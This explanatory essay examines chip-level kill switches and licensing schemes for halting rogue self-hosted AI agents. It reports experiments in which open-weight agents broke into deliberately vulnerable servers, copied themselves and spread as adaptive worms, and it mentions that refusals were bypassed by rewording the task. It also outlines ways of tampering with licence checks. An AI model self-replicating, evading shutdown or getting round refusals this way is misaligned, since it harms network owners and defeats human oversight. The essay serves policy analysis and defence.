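# A hardware override as an emergency backstop against rogue self-hosted AI agents

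## Self-hosted agents and who can switch them off

A hardware override is a mechanism in a computer chip that lets someone other than the chip's owner stop it from computing. The proposal concerns AI agents on privately owned machines, where no supplier or cloud company can switch them off. A company that runs an AI system in its own data centre can turn it off without an override. Supporters argue that if a self-hosted agent starts doing serious harm and its owner will not or cannot stop it, a halt built into the chip may be the only defence left. Opponents answer that whoever controls the override can turn off everyone's agents, which they consider the greater danger. Others think society has enough ways to stop a dangerous agent without a hardware override.

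The override is a type of AI kill switch, an idea that became a political topic in the United States in 2026. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that policymakers have proposed compulsory kill switches for AI systems. Some of the proposals would let government officials order the switches to be used. Refineries and chemical plants already have similar emergency shutdown systems. An AI agent can be harder to shut down than a refinery because its parts may be in different places and belong to different people.

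### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as sending an email or running code. It is built around a model, which is a very large file of numbers (called parameters, or weights) set by training. On its own, a model can only take in text and produce text.

The actions come from a second piece of software, which developers call a harness. It sends the model the goal and a list of available tools. When the model replies with a command, such as one to open a web page, the harness runs it and sends back the result, and the model produces the next command. The loop runs until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

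A harness will run on almost any computer, but a capable model needs chips that can do enormous numbers of multiplications quickly, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). To affect anything beyond its own machine, an agent also needs an internet connection and accounts, such as an email address, a payment card or a login to somebody's server.

If the agent loses any of these parts, it stalls, at least until someone replaces the missing part. Whoever controls a part can therefore switch the agent off, and who controls each part depends mostly on where the model runs.

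### Three places to run the model

In the most convenient arrangement, the harness runs on the owner's computer and the model runs in the data centre of the company that made it. Every step of the agent's work requires a response from the model over the internet, so the company can stop the agent immediately by refusing its requests or closing the account. The owner may be able to restart it by signing up again under another name or pointing the harness at a rival's model.

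An owner who wants to avoid the model's supplier can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. Ball (2025) notes in a footnote to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the developers of such models often cannot monitor how people use them. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. Many owners will still need to rent a server to run the model. The cloud company may not know what the server is doing, but it can suspend the server within minutes once it has a reason to.

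In the last arrangement, the owner downloads an open-weight model and runs both it and the harness on hardware the owner controls, with no hosting company involved. This is the strict sense of "self-hosted agent", and the one that matters for the override. Outsiders cannot stop the computing itself from a distance, but they can still close the agent's email account, cut its internet line or visit the owner in person. Whether such measures are enough is one of the main points in dispute.

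| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who can stop the model, besides the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Local software calling a company's model | The company's data centre | The company that supplies the model |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | A cloud company's data centre | The cloud company |
| Open-weight model on the owner's machine | The owner's premises | Nobody, from a distance |

Many agents that people call self-hosted run only their harness on a home computer. The model runs in a company's data centre, so the company can still switch it off. There appears to be no published count of how many agents work this way and how many run entirely on their owners' hardware. The first kind is probably common, because the models that companies keep to themselves are better than any that fit on a home computer. If a "self-hosted" agent reported to have gone rogue was using a model run by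 a company, the incident is weak evidence that a hardware override is needed. An override in the owner's laptop would also be in the wrong chip, since the model runs on the company's hardware.

### What a private machine can run

*Local AI comes from China and fits on a consumer GPU* (2026), a blog post by someone with a gaming laptop, points out that an open model isn't necessarily one people can host themselves. Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but they are hard to run because a chip works at a reasonable speed only if the whole model fits in its memory.

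Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory that then cost under $2,500, could hold a model of around 40 billion parameters. The estimate assumes that each parameter is compressed to about four bits, so the model takes up roughly 0.54 bytes per parameter. It also sets aside about 6.6 GB for the text the model is currently working on, assumed to be 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), and about 2 GB for supporting software. Agents accumulate long histories of commands and results, which take up more memory and leave less room for the model. At 20,000 tokens, the working text takes up about 15 GB, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits has roughly 25 billion parameters.

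*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that by May 2026 a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory could run DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that a programmer had compressed to 80.8 GB. DeepSeek scored only one point higher on the same index than Qwen3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that took up just 15 GB. Both scores came from uncompressed versions, and the article estimates that compression typically lowers the score of a model like Qwen by one to three points, and DeepSeek's by slightly more.

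The best comparison for the end of 2026 is the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm revised the index in October, so the new scores run lower than the ones from May. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the new version, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public a week later, scored 46. A DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters, which would need about 300 GB even after compression, scored 33. Nanbeige4.3-33B, which fits on a laptop, scored 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Qwen3.8 27B, the successor to the small model above, also scored 20.

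"Self-hosted" covers a wide range. A hobbyist with one good machine can run the 20-point model, while a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group with its own racks of servers can run the 46-point one. No outsider has an off switch for either.

How far behind is that in time? For open-weight models of any size, several measurements roughly agree:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked back from each open-weight release to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and, since closed models kept improving, 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.
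- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. A stricter test, under which the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the closed model it was catching up with, gave six.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and arrived at about 4.4 months.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by three to six months, though there is some reason to suspect that the true lag is longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The gap between the best open and closed models also grew from 3 points to 12 when the October revision of the Intelligence Index moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Closed laboratories keep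 some of their strongest models unreleased, and none of these measurements include those models.

The most recent direct estimate for a single home machine dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months and warned that the real-world lag might be somewhat longer. A rough check against Epoch's 2026 data gives a similar answer. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. With the laptop models now at 20 points and the leader at 58, a year or more seems a fair guess for late 2026.

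An open-weight model on a private server may be closer to the frontier at command-line work than its overall score suggests. This matters because an agent that breaks into other people's systems spends much of its time at the command line. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests this kind of work, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model in October, open or closed, at 67%. Nanbeige's laptop model scored 30% and Qwen3.8 27B only 6%.

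Home machines are also slow. Nanbeige's model produced an average of 158,000 tokens per task on the index. Going by the laptop speeds in the Hugging Face article, a model of that size should generate about 20 tokens a second. At that speed, one task would take more than two hours, and longer in practice because generation slows as the working text grows. A single laptop is therefore a poor base for a fast, large-scale attack, though it will be a better one next year, when it may be able to run a model as good as today's best.

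### Malicious, careless and hijacked owners

A rogue agent is one that is doing serious harm to others, whether its owner wants the harm, fails to prevent it, or has lost control of the agent. Each case needs a different remedy because the owners would react differently to being told about the harm.

A malicious owner is using the agent to cause harm and will try to keep it running. If someone closes its accounts or blocks its connection, the owner sets up new ones. *Rogue AI*, Furze's blog post about a run of incidents in 2026, mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, presumably run by someone who wanted the records.

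A careless owner has given an agent vague instructions and wide permissions and then stopped paying attention. Furze's other example is mild: somebody's AI assistant bumped a stranger off the waiting list at an Australian gym. The same inattention could do far more damage with a more capable agent and access to something more important than a gym. But a careless owner will normally pull the plug when asked. What outsiders need in this case is a name and a phone number, and an owner who picks up before the damage is done. (Neither of Furze's incidents need have involved a self-hosted model. Owners can be malicious or careless in any of the three arrangements.)

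The hijacked owner did not choose to run an agent. Either an intruder has taken over the computer and is running one on it, or an agent has copied itself there. Researchers have tested this kind of self-copying in experiments discussed later. Public examples involving AI agents are hard to find, but criminals have run ordinary malware on strangers' computers for decades, and a machine with a powerful GPU is an obvious target. This owner would gladly stop the agent but may not know it exists. Halting the chip would stop it, but would also shut down the victim's machine.

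The case for a hardware override is strongest when the agent's owner is malicious, because other owners have a motive to cooperate with a shutdown. But malicious owners also have the most reason to tamper with the chip or buy one without an override.

### The levels at which someone can intervene

The override can be compared with its alternatives using a CSET analysis in which Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by the level of the system at which they act. The levels run from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications networks through which an AI system affects the world. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown. They need not have developed the AI system or own the technology.

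At every level, the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the links between many. Someone with access to the power supply can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader actions cause more collateral damage, and Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. To do that, responders need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant switch and how to contact them. They also need a way to check afterwards that the shutdown worked.

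When a malicious person uses a commercial model, defenders' options include restricting access to the model, blocking the harness, filtering internet addresses and disconnecting the chips. If the person self-hosts the agent instead, no company can restrict access to the model, and the harness is a private copy that outsiders can't block. Address filtering is still possible, because internet providers and the operators of the systems under attack can do it. Disconnecting the chip is physically as easy as before, but only the owner is in a position to do it. A hardware override would let someone else do it too, in most designs by making the chip depend on a licence, a signed permission that expires unless an outside body renews it.

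## How a hardware override would work

The simplest override would be a chip that shuts down when it receives an "off" signal, but an owner who wants to keep an agent running could block the signal. Although the agent usually has to be online to do harm, its owner can filter out the shutdown message and let the agent's own traffic through. Petrie (2025) sets out the most detailed public design for an override in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, and rejects an "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

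Petrie's chip instead works only while it has a recent licence, and stops by itself when the licence runs out. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding to stop the brakes coming on. To halt a chip, the authorizer (the person or body that issues licences) declines to issue the next one. Disconnecting the chip from the network no longer helps its owner avoid a shutdown, because it also cuts off renewals. The drawback is that the chip also stops when renewals fail by accident, such as when a network link breaks.

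### From request to halt

Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block works independently and repeats the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number, 128 bits long, that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects these numbers from its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the owner's computer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs each number with a private key that only it holds. The result is a licence that works for that number alone.
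4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. The allowance drops by one with every operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The public key can check signatures but can't produce them, so an owner who takes the chip apart and reads the key still can't forge a licence.

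The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so an owner who has been refused a renewal loses any remaining allowance if the machine is switched off or loses power.

Each block controls a simple function that the chip needs. One might handle additions, while another sends packets of data left or right depending on the first digit of their address. If a few of these parts stop working, the whole computation goes wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

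The blocks are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 billion transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of them, or 0.5%, and about the same share of the chip's area.

Although the extra blocks would take up little of the chip's area, thousands of them would complicate its layout, and a flaw in them could stop a legitimate owner's work. Each chip would also have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers at every renewal. Operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet may dislike this, since an attacker could hide stolen data in a stream of random-looking numbers.

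### How long a refused chip keeps running

If the authorizer decides not to renew a chip's licence, the chip can keep running until its current licence expires. Suppose that a licence lasts for a time T when the chip is fully busy, and that each renewal arrives just as the last licence runs out. The decision is equally likely to come at any point in that cycle, so the chip runs for another T/2 on average, and for T at most.

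Petrie doesn't settle on a value for T, assuming two licences a day in one calculation and one a day in another. Petrie also suggests making licences last for days, to leave time to repair a failed network before honest owners' chips stop. A variant of the block that uses no cryptography would renew monthly.

These figures understate the delay for a chip that is often idle, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. A chip running at a fraction *u* of full speed takes T/*u* to use up the same allowance, so at a quarter of full speed every delay is four times as long.

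| Licence lasts, at full load | Average delay | Longest delay | Longest delay at a quarter of full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 2 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 4 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 28 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 120 days |

A self-hosted agent may well put only a light load on its GPU. It spends part of its time waiting for web pages to open and commands to finish. Even while the agent is writing, a GPU that serves only that agent spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory and uses only a small part of its capacity for arithmetic. If the blocks count arithmetic, an allowance meant for a busy data centre could keep such a chip running for many times T. Counting clock cycles instead would largely fix this.

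Owners might also stockpile licences. If an owner has *k* unused licences when the authorizer refuses to renew, the longest delay grows from T to (*k* + 1)T. In Petrie's 2025 design, each licence works only with the block's current random number, so an owner can't store licences for later. The allowance could still build up if the authorizer approved renewals early.

### Cheaper versions

An override may not need new circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Each licence names one chip by its device ID, has a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles. The firmware checks that the ID matches, that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It then counts down the cycles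 and halts the chip at zero.

The example licence in the paper grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. It would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU. An owner could save up several licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

Licences may have to last longer because the chip's memory is limited. The chip has to keep a permanent record of the licences it has used, and Petrie thinks it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years can accept a new licence only every 18 days, which makes the average delay nine days. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie instead proposes that they request fresh authorization each time, much as in the later design.

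Firmware is attractive because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could have the system within a year. According to Nvidia's public documents, the H100 already has the main security features needed, since it checks that its firmware is genuine and blocks a return to older versions. But owners of chips already sold would have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy access to future chips. The check would also be easier to defeat than thousands of separate blocks, because someone with physical access to the chip and the right equipment would need to beat only one mechanism.

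Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed a milder penalty in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes their scheme, which cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The researchers called it offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no live connection to the authorizer. The owner of an isolated machine could email its device ID to the authorizer and bring the licence back on a memory stick.

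*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that measures the work and a throttle that limits the chip when the grant runs out. The meter could measure hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory, and modern GPUs already track many of these. Several meters together would be harder to fool than one.

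Slowing a machine to 1% of its normal speed might not be enough to stop an agent on a server. A laptop that needs a little over two hours for a typical task would take about nine days. But a server that normally produces 2,000 tokens a second would still produce 20, which is about the laptop's ordinary speed. The throttle would also have to limit memory transfers, because a single agent uses so little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity that limiting arithmetic alone might hardly slow it.

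Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent, let customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors. It doesn't seem to have sold well. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025, after complaints that customers were in effect paying twice for the same hardware. The product is decent evidence that a manufacturer can ship a chip with licensed functions, but much weaker evidence that the lock would hold against an owner determined to break it.

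### Stopping one chip or all of them

In a general halt, the authorizer stops issuing licences to everyone, or issues them more slowly. It doesn't need information about particular chips. Petrie imagines regulators doing this if they discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system. The chips would stop at different times. If their renewal dates were evenly spread and they were all fully busy, half would have stopped after T/2 and all of them after T.

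A selective halt stops particular chips and leaves the rest running. In Petrie's example, an inspection finds some chips missing, and the regulator stops renewing their licences. To use a selective halt against a rogue agent, the authorizer must know which chip the agent is running on. That takes an investigation, and probably a register of who owns which chip. The authorizer must also be able to recognise that chip's requests.

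The authorizer can easily recognise them in the firmware version, where every licence names a device. In the 2025 design, the random numbers don't identify the chip they came from, and the blocks in the main version store no secret that a chip could use to prove its identity. An owner who had been refused could therefore ask a friend with an approved chip to submit the numbers as their own. To prevent this, the authorizer would need a further safeguard, such as checking the private identity key that some chips already contain or capping the number of licences each owner can request. Petrie also describes a variant in which each block combines a permanent ID with a counter instead of generating a random number, so the authorizer could see which block had made the request.

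Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that someone who steals one key can't unlock every chip. Batch keys would also allow something between a selective and a general halt. If a shipment went missing, the authorizer could stop signing for that batch without identifying each chip in it.

### What the design is meant to defend against

Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and stopping a single desktop computer is not among the paper's aims. The main opponent it considers is a secret private project with about $1 billion and plenty of hardware expertise that tries to unlock chips in bulk. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a government that attacks the chips openly.

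An attacker might try "glitching", which means using a sudden change in voltage or a laser pulse to make a circuit skip a check. Glitching is unreliable even against a single circuit, and the attacker would have to glitch thousands. An attacker might also try to rewire the chip with a focused ion beam, but this would take thousands of precise edits per chip, on features too small for most of the machines that do such work.

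These obstacles would also protect a single chip, and they would probably defeat a hobbyist. But part of the protection comes from having to repeat the attack thousands of times. If a specialist laboratory could unlock one chip a month, that would be useless to someone building a data centre but enough for a criminal group that needs one chip for one agent. In a 2024 paper, Petrie states that the attacks that matter most are those that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

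Other supporters of chip licensing have also had large users in mind. O'Gara and colleagues want to focus on frontier developers, who they say typically use more than 100,000 H100s, and think governing start-ups and academics this way is less feasible and less desirable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that operating licences should go mainly on data-centre AI chips. It saw a possible use for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs if those GPUs came under export controls. Using the override as a backstop against self-hosted agents would therefore require a wider scheme than these supporters proposed, and one that works against an owner with a single chip.

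### How close it is to being built

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Ansari graded off-switches built into chips as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, meaning the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari repeats an estimate from the CNAS report that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms. It would take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

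These add up to between five and a half and eight years. If the chip firms started at the end of 2026, the override would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate is almost three years old, and AI tools may have shortened the design work since then, but they would do less to get owners to replace working hardware sooner. The models that laptops can run trail the best closed models by perhaps a year, so many people will be able to run agents far more capable than today's well before an override could be common.

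It also isn't settled which design the firms would build. Ansari compares three:

- **Petrie's scattered blocks** have the advantage of redundancy, but no tamper-proof casing surrounds them.
- **A single "guarantee processor"** would sit in a sealed enclosure and check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily, and it could permanently disable the chip if someone broke the seal. But it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures for how much it would slow the chip down.
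- **The performance counters already in GPUs** would be the cheapest starting point. Ansari considers them the weakest against a hostile owner, because manufacturers designed them for debugging and firmware can reach them.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters to regulate cooperative companies domestically, and the sealed processor to check compliance with international agreements. A malicious owner at home is a different problem, because they won't cooperate as a regulated company might, and an inspector is unlikely to visit to check for a broken seal.

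### Nvidia's Sentry and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, sounds much closer to completion. NVIDIA (2026) introduced it as a way to enforce safety rules in both software and hardware. The hardware part is called Sentry. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) uses the popular name in its headline, but the article describes a safety net for companies that deploy agents, not a universal off switch.

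Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic for the computer running the agent. This processor is on the agent's only path to its model (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry checks the requests that pass through against a set of rules and examines the agent's working memory for signs of trouble. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can contain it within milliseconds. The agent can't turn Sentry off because it has no access to the BlueField-4.

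The owner, meaning the company that runs the agents, buys the equipment and sets Sentry's rules. Sentry could help an owner who is worried about losing control of an agent, and it would act far faster than an expiring licence. But a malicious owner would leave it out or write rules that allow the attack. Sentry isn't a hardware override in the sense used here, because it gives no outsider the authority to stop the chip.

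The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, does involve outsiders, but it concerns where chips are. It aims to catch advanced AI chips that smugglers divert to China and other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the committee replaced the bill's original text.

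The new version would require exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is that within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. This applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not cover a chip sold to a home user in the United States. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill introduced in 2025 covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories.

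A location tracker of the kind the bill's supporters favour could not stop a chip. It locates the chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal to and from it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a kill switch. The requirement Rehman quotes from the committee's version is about detecting diversion and doesn't call for halting chips.

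A tracker could become part of an override if the chip also had to stop whenever its location couldn't be verified. Ansari discusses proposals for this "region locking", which the Act wouldn't require.

The Act was still not law in early December 2026. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, presumably including the Act.

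## The case that only the chip can stop a rogue agent

Supporters of a hardware override can argue for it by elimination. They go through everyone else who might stop a dangerous self-hosted agent, explain why each would fail, and arrive at the chip:

1. Some open-weight models will be capable enough to run agents that do serious harm.
2. Some owners will refuse to stop such an agent, and others will be unable to.
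3. No company supplies the model or hosts the computer, so no company can stop the agent.
4. Everything else that outsiders could do is too slow or too destructive.
5. A halt built into the hardware is therefore the only defence left.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but several authors defend parts of it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that governments should worry less about who can download a model and more about the hardware that runs it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, doubt that anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread across home computers. Neither paper concludes that only the chip can stop a rogue agent. Gomes wants the chip as one of four layers of control, and Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone.

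### Bostrom's urn

The philosophical model for the argument is Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In Bostrom's best-known hypothetical example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but the few who did would destroy cities.

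Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses that phrase for a world in which governments can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would choose destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

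The argument holds even if very few owners are malicious. Suppose a million people own a machine that can run a dangerous agent, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for an attack. The chance that none of them does is 0.99999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. If each owner were ten times less likely to attack, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one attack.

Bostrom lists four ways to make such a world safe: hold back the dangerous technology, change people's motives, police everyone closely enough to stop misuse before it gets far, and set up effective global governance. He thinks the first two could help but doubts they would be enough, which leaves policing and global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when the system detects something suspicious.

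Bostrom considers this remedy risky to build, even if the builders mean well, because a government could use it to crush its opponents and stay in power forever.

A hardware override would be far less intrusive, because it stops a machine and doesn't watch a person. But this also means that it can't detect an attack, and Bostrom's policing depends on detection as well as intervention. Officials would learn from the tags that someone was building a bomb, whereas somebody would have to notice a rogue agent's attack by other means before using the override.

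The hypothesis also applies only to technologies that are black balls. A tool that lets one person do a great deal of damage might still not justify measures designed for home-made nuclear weapons.

### Two experiments with open-weight agents

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that an open-weight agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of itself there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 trials. In a typical trial, the agent ran on one machine and had to attack another on the same isolated network. The target machine ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break in and copy over its model, its harness and the software needed to run them, and it received no further help. A trial counted as a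 success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Hardware | Refused the task | Took full control of the target | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 | 4% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 0% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 19% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | 10% | 97% | 81% |

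The last two columns leave out refusals. If refusals count as failures, the rate for the largest Qwen model falls from 19% to 7%. But refusals are a weak defence, since the researchers got past some of them by describing the task differently.

Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it copied a Qwen model instead. Its result suggests what open-weight models would soon be able to do. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in only 6% of its runs. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by three to six months, an open-weight model that could match Opus 4.6 at this task probably appeared by the end of August 2026.

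The researchers also tested whether a copy could attack another machine. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada, with targets in the United States, Finland and India. It spread to all three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy could have continued if the researchers hadn't stopped it. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed. In repeated tests with the largest Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third.

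Low success rates matter less for a program that copies itself than for most software. The number of copies grows as long as each one makes, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to make one other. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take about as long, this would take about 9 to 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

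A lack of targets would probably limit the agent sooner than a lack of time. Each new machine needs a GPU with enough memory to run the model, and few servers on the public internet have one. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could find those servers, because the researchers gave it the target's address.

The researchers had also made the targets easy. Each had a single simple flaw, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that the systems were intentionally vulnerable and that the agent had only done what it was told. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the steps as fairly standard intrusion tasks. Copying a language model also creates far more traffic than copying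 an ordinary worm. The largest Qwen model took up about 119 GB, and a company that monitors its network ought to notice a transfer of that size. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, which is also where the suitable GPUs are.

It is less clear whether the agent could do the same from a home computer. Air and colleagues say the 27-billion-parameter model is small enough for a top gaming card, but they ran it on a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. According to Epoch AI's memory calculations, a gaming card would run out of memory as the agent's working text grew, and a laptop with more memory would be slow.

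In June, a team led from the University of Toronto went further and built a complete computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of attacks, so defenders can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one A100 GPU, to devise an attack for each machine it reached.

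The team released it into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and smart devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept trying until one got in. The worm could also use published information about flaws discovered after its model was trained. On three machines with such flaws, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

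This network was also unusually vulnerable. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm still took about five days to reach half of the network, because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. But it also had no ability to hide, because the researchers had deliberately left that out. They also withheld the harness, which contributed greatly to the result, so a criminal would have to build a substitute.

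The worm's dependence on a few GPUs supports the case for acting at the chip. Most of the machines it infected could not run a language model, so the copies on them sent their queries to copies on the network's five machines with GPUs. Halting those GPUs and the attacker's own would leave the copies on the other 28 machines without a model to direct them. Every GPU would have to be halted, because the worm was designed to switch to another if one went down. There is some doubt about how well the worm could have set up the model on its own, because the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs in the main experiments to save hardware. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

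These experiments are strong evidence that open-weight agents can seriously damage a badly defended network, and the models tested are already out of date. They don't show that such agents can get through good defences, and a worm in a company's network falls far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. To argue that agents could reach that threshold, supporters of an override have to rely on forecasts of what later models will be able to do.

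### Owners who will not or cannot stop it

The case for an override is strongest when an AI agent's owner is malicious. It isn't weakened by what Watkins told Live Science, that the nearer danger is criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. That remark is a good reply to anyone who fears that AI systems will soon escape and multiply on their own. Air and colleagues accept that current models may have no lasting drive to copy themselves, and note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

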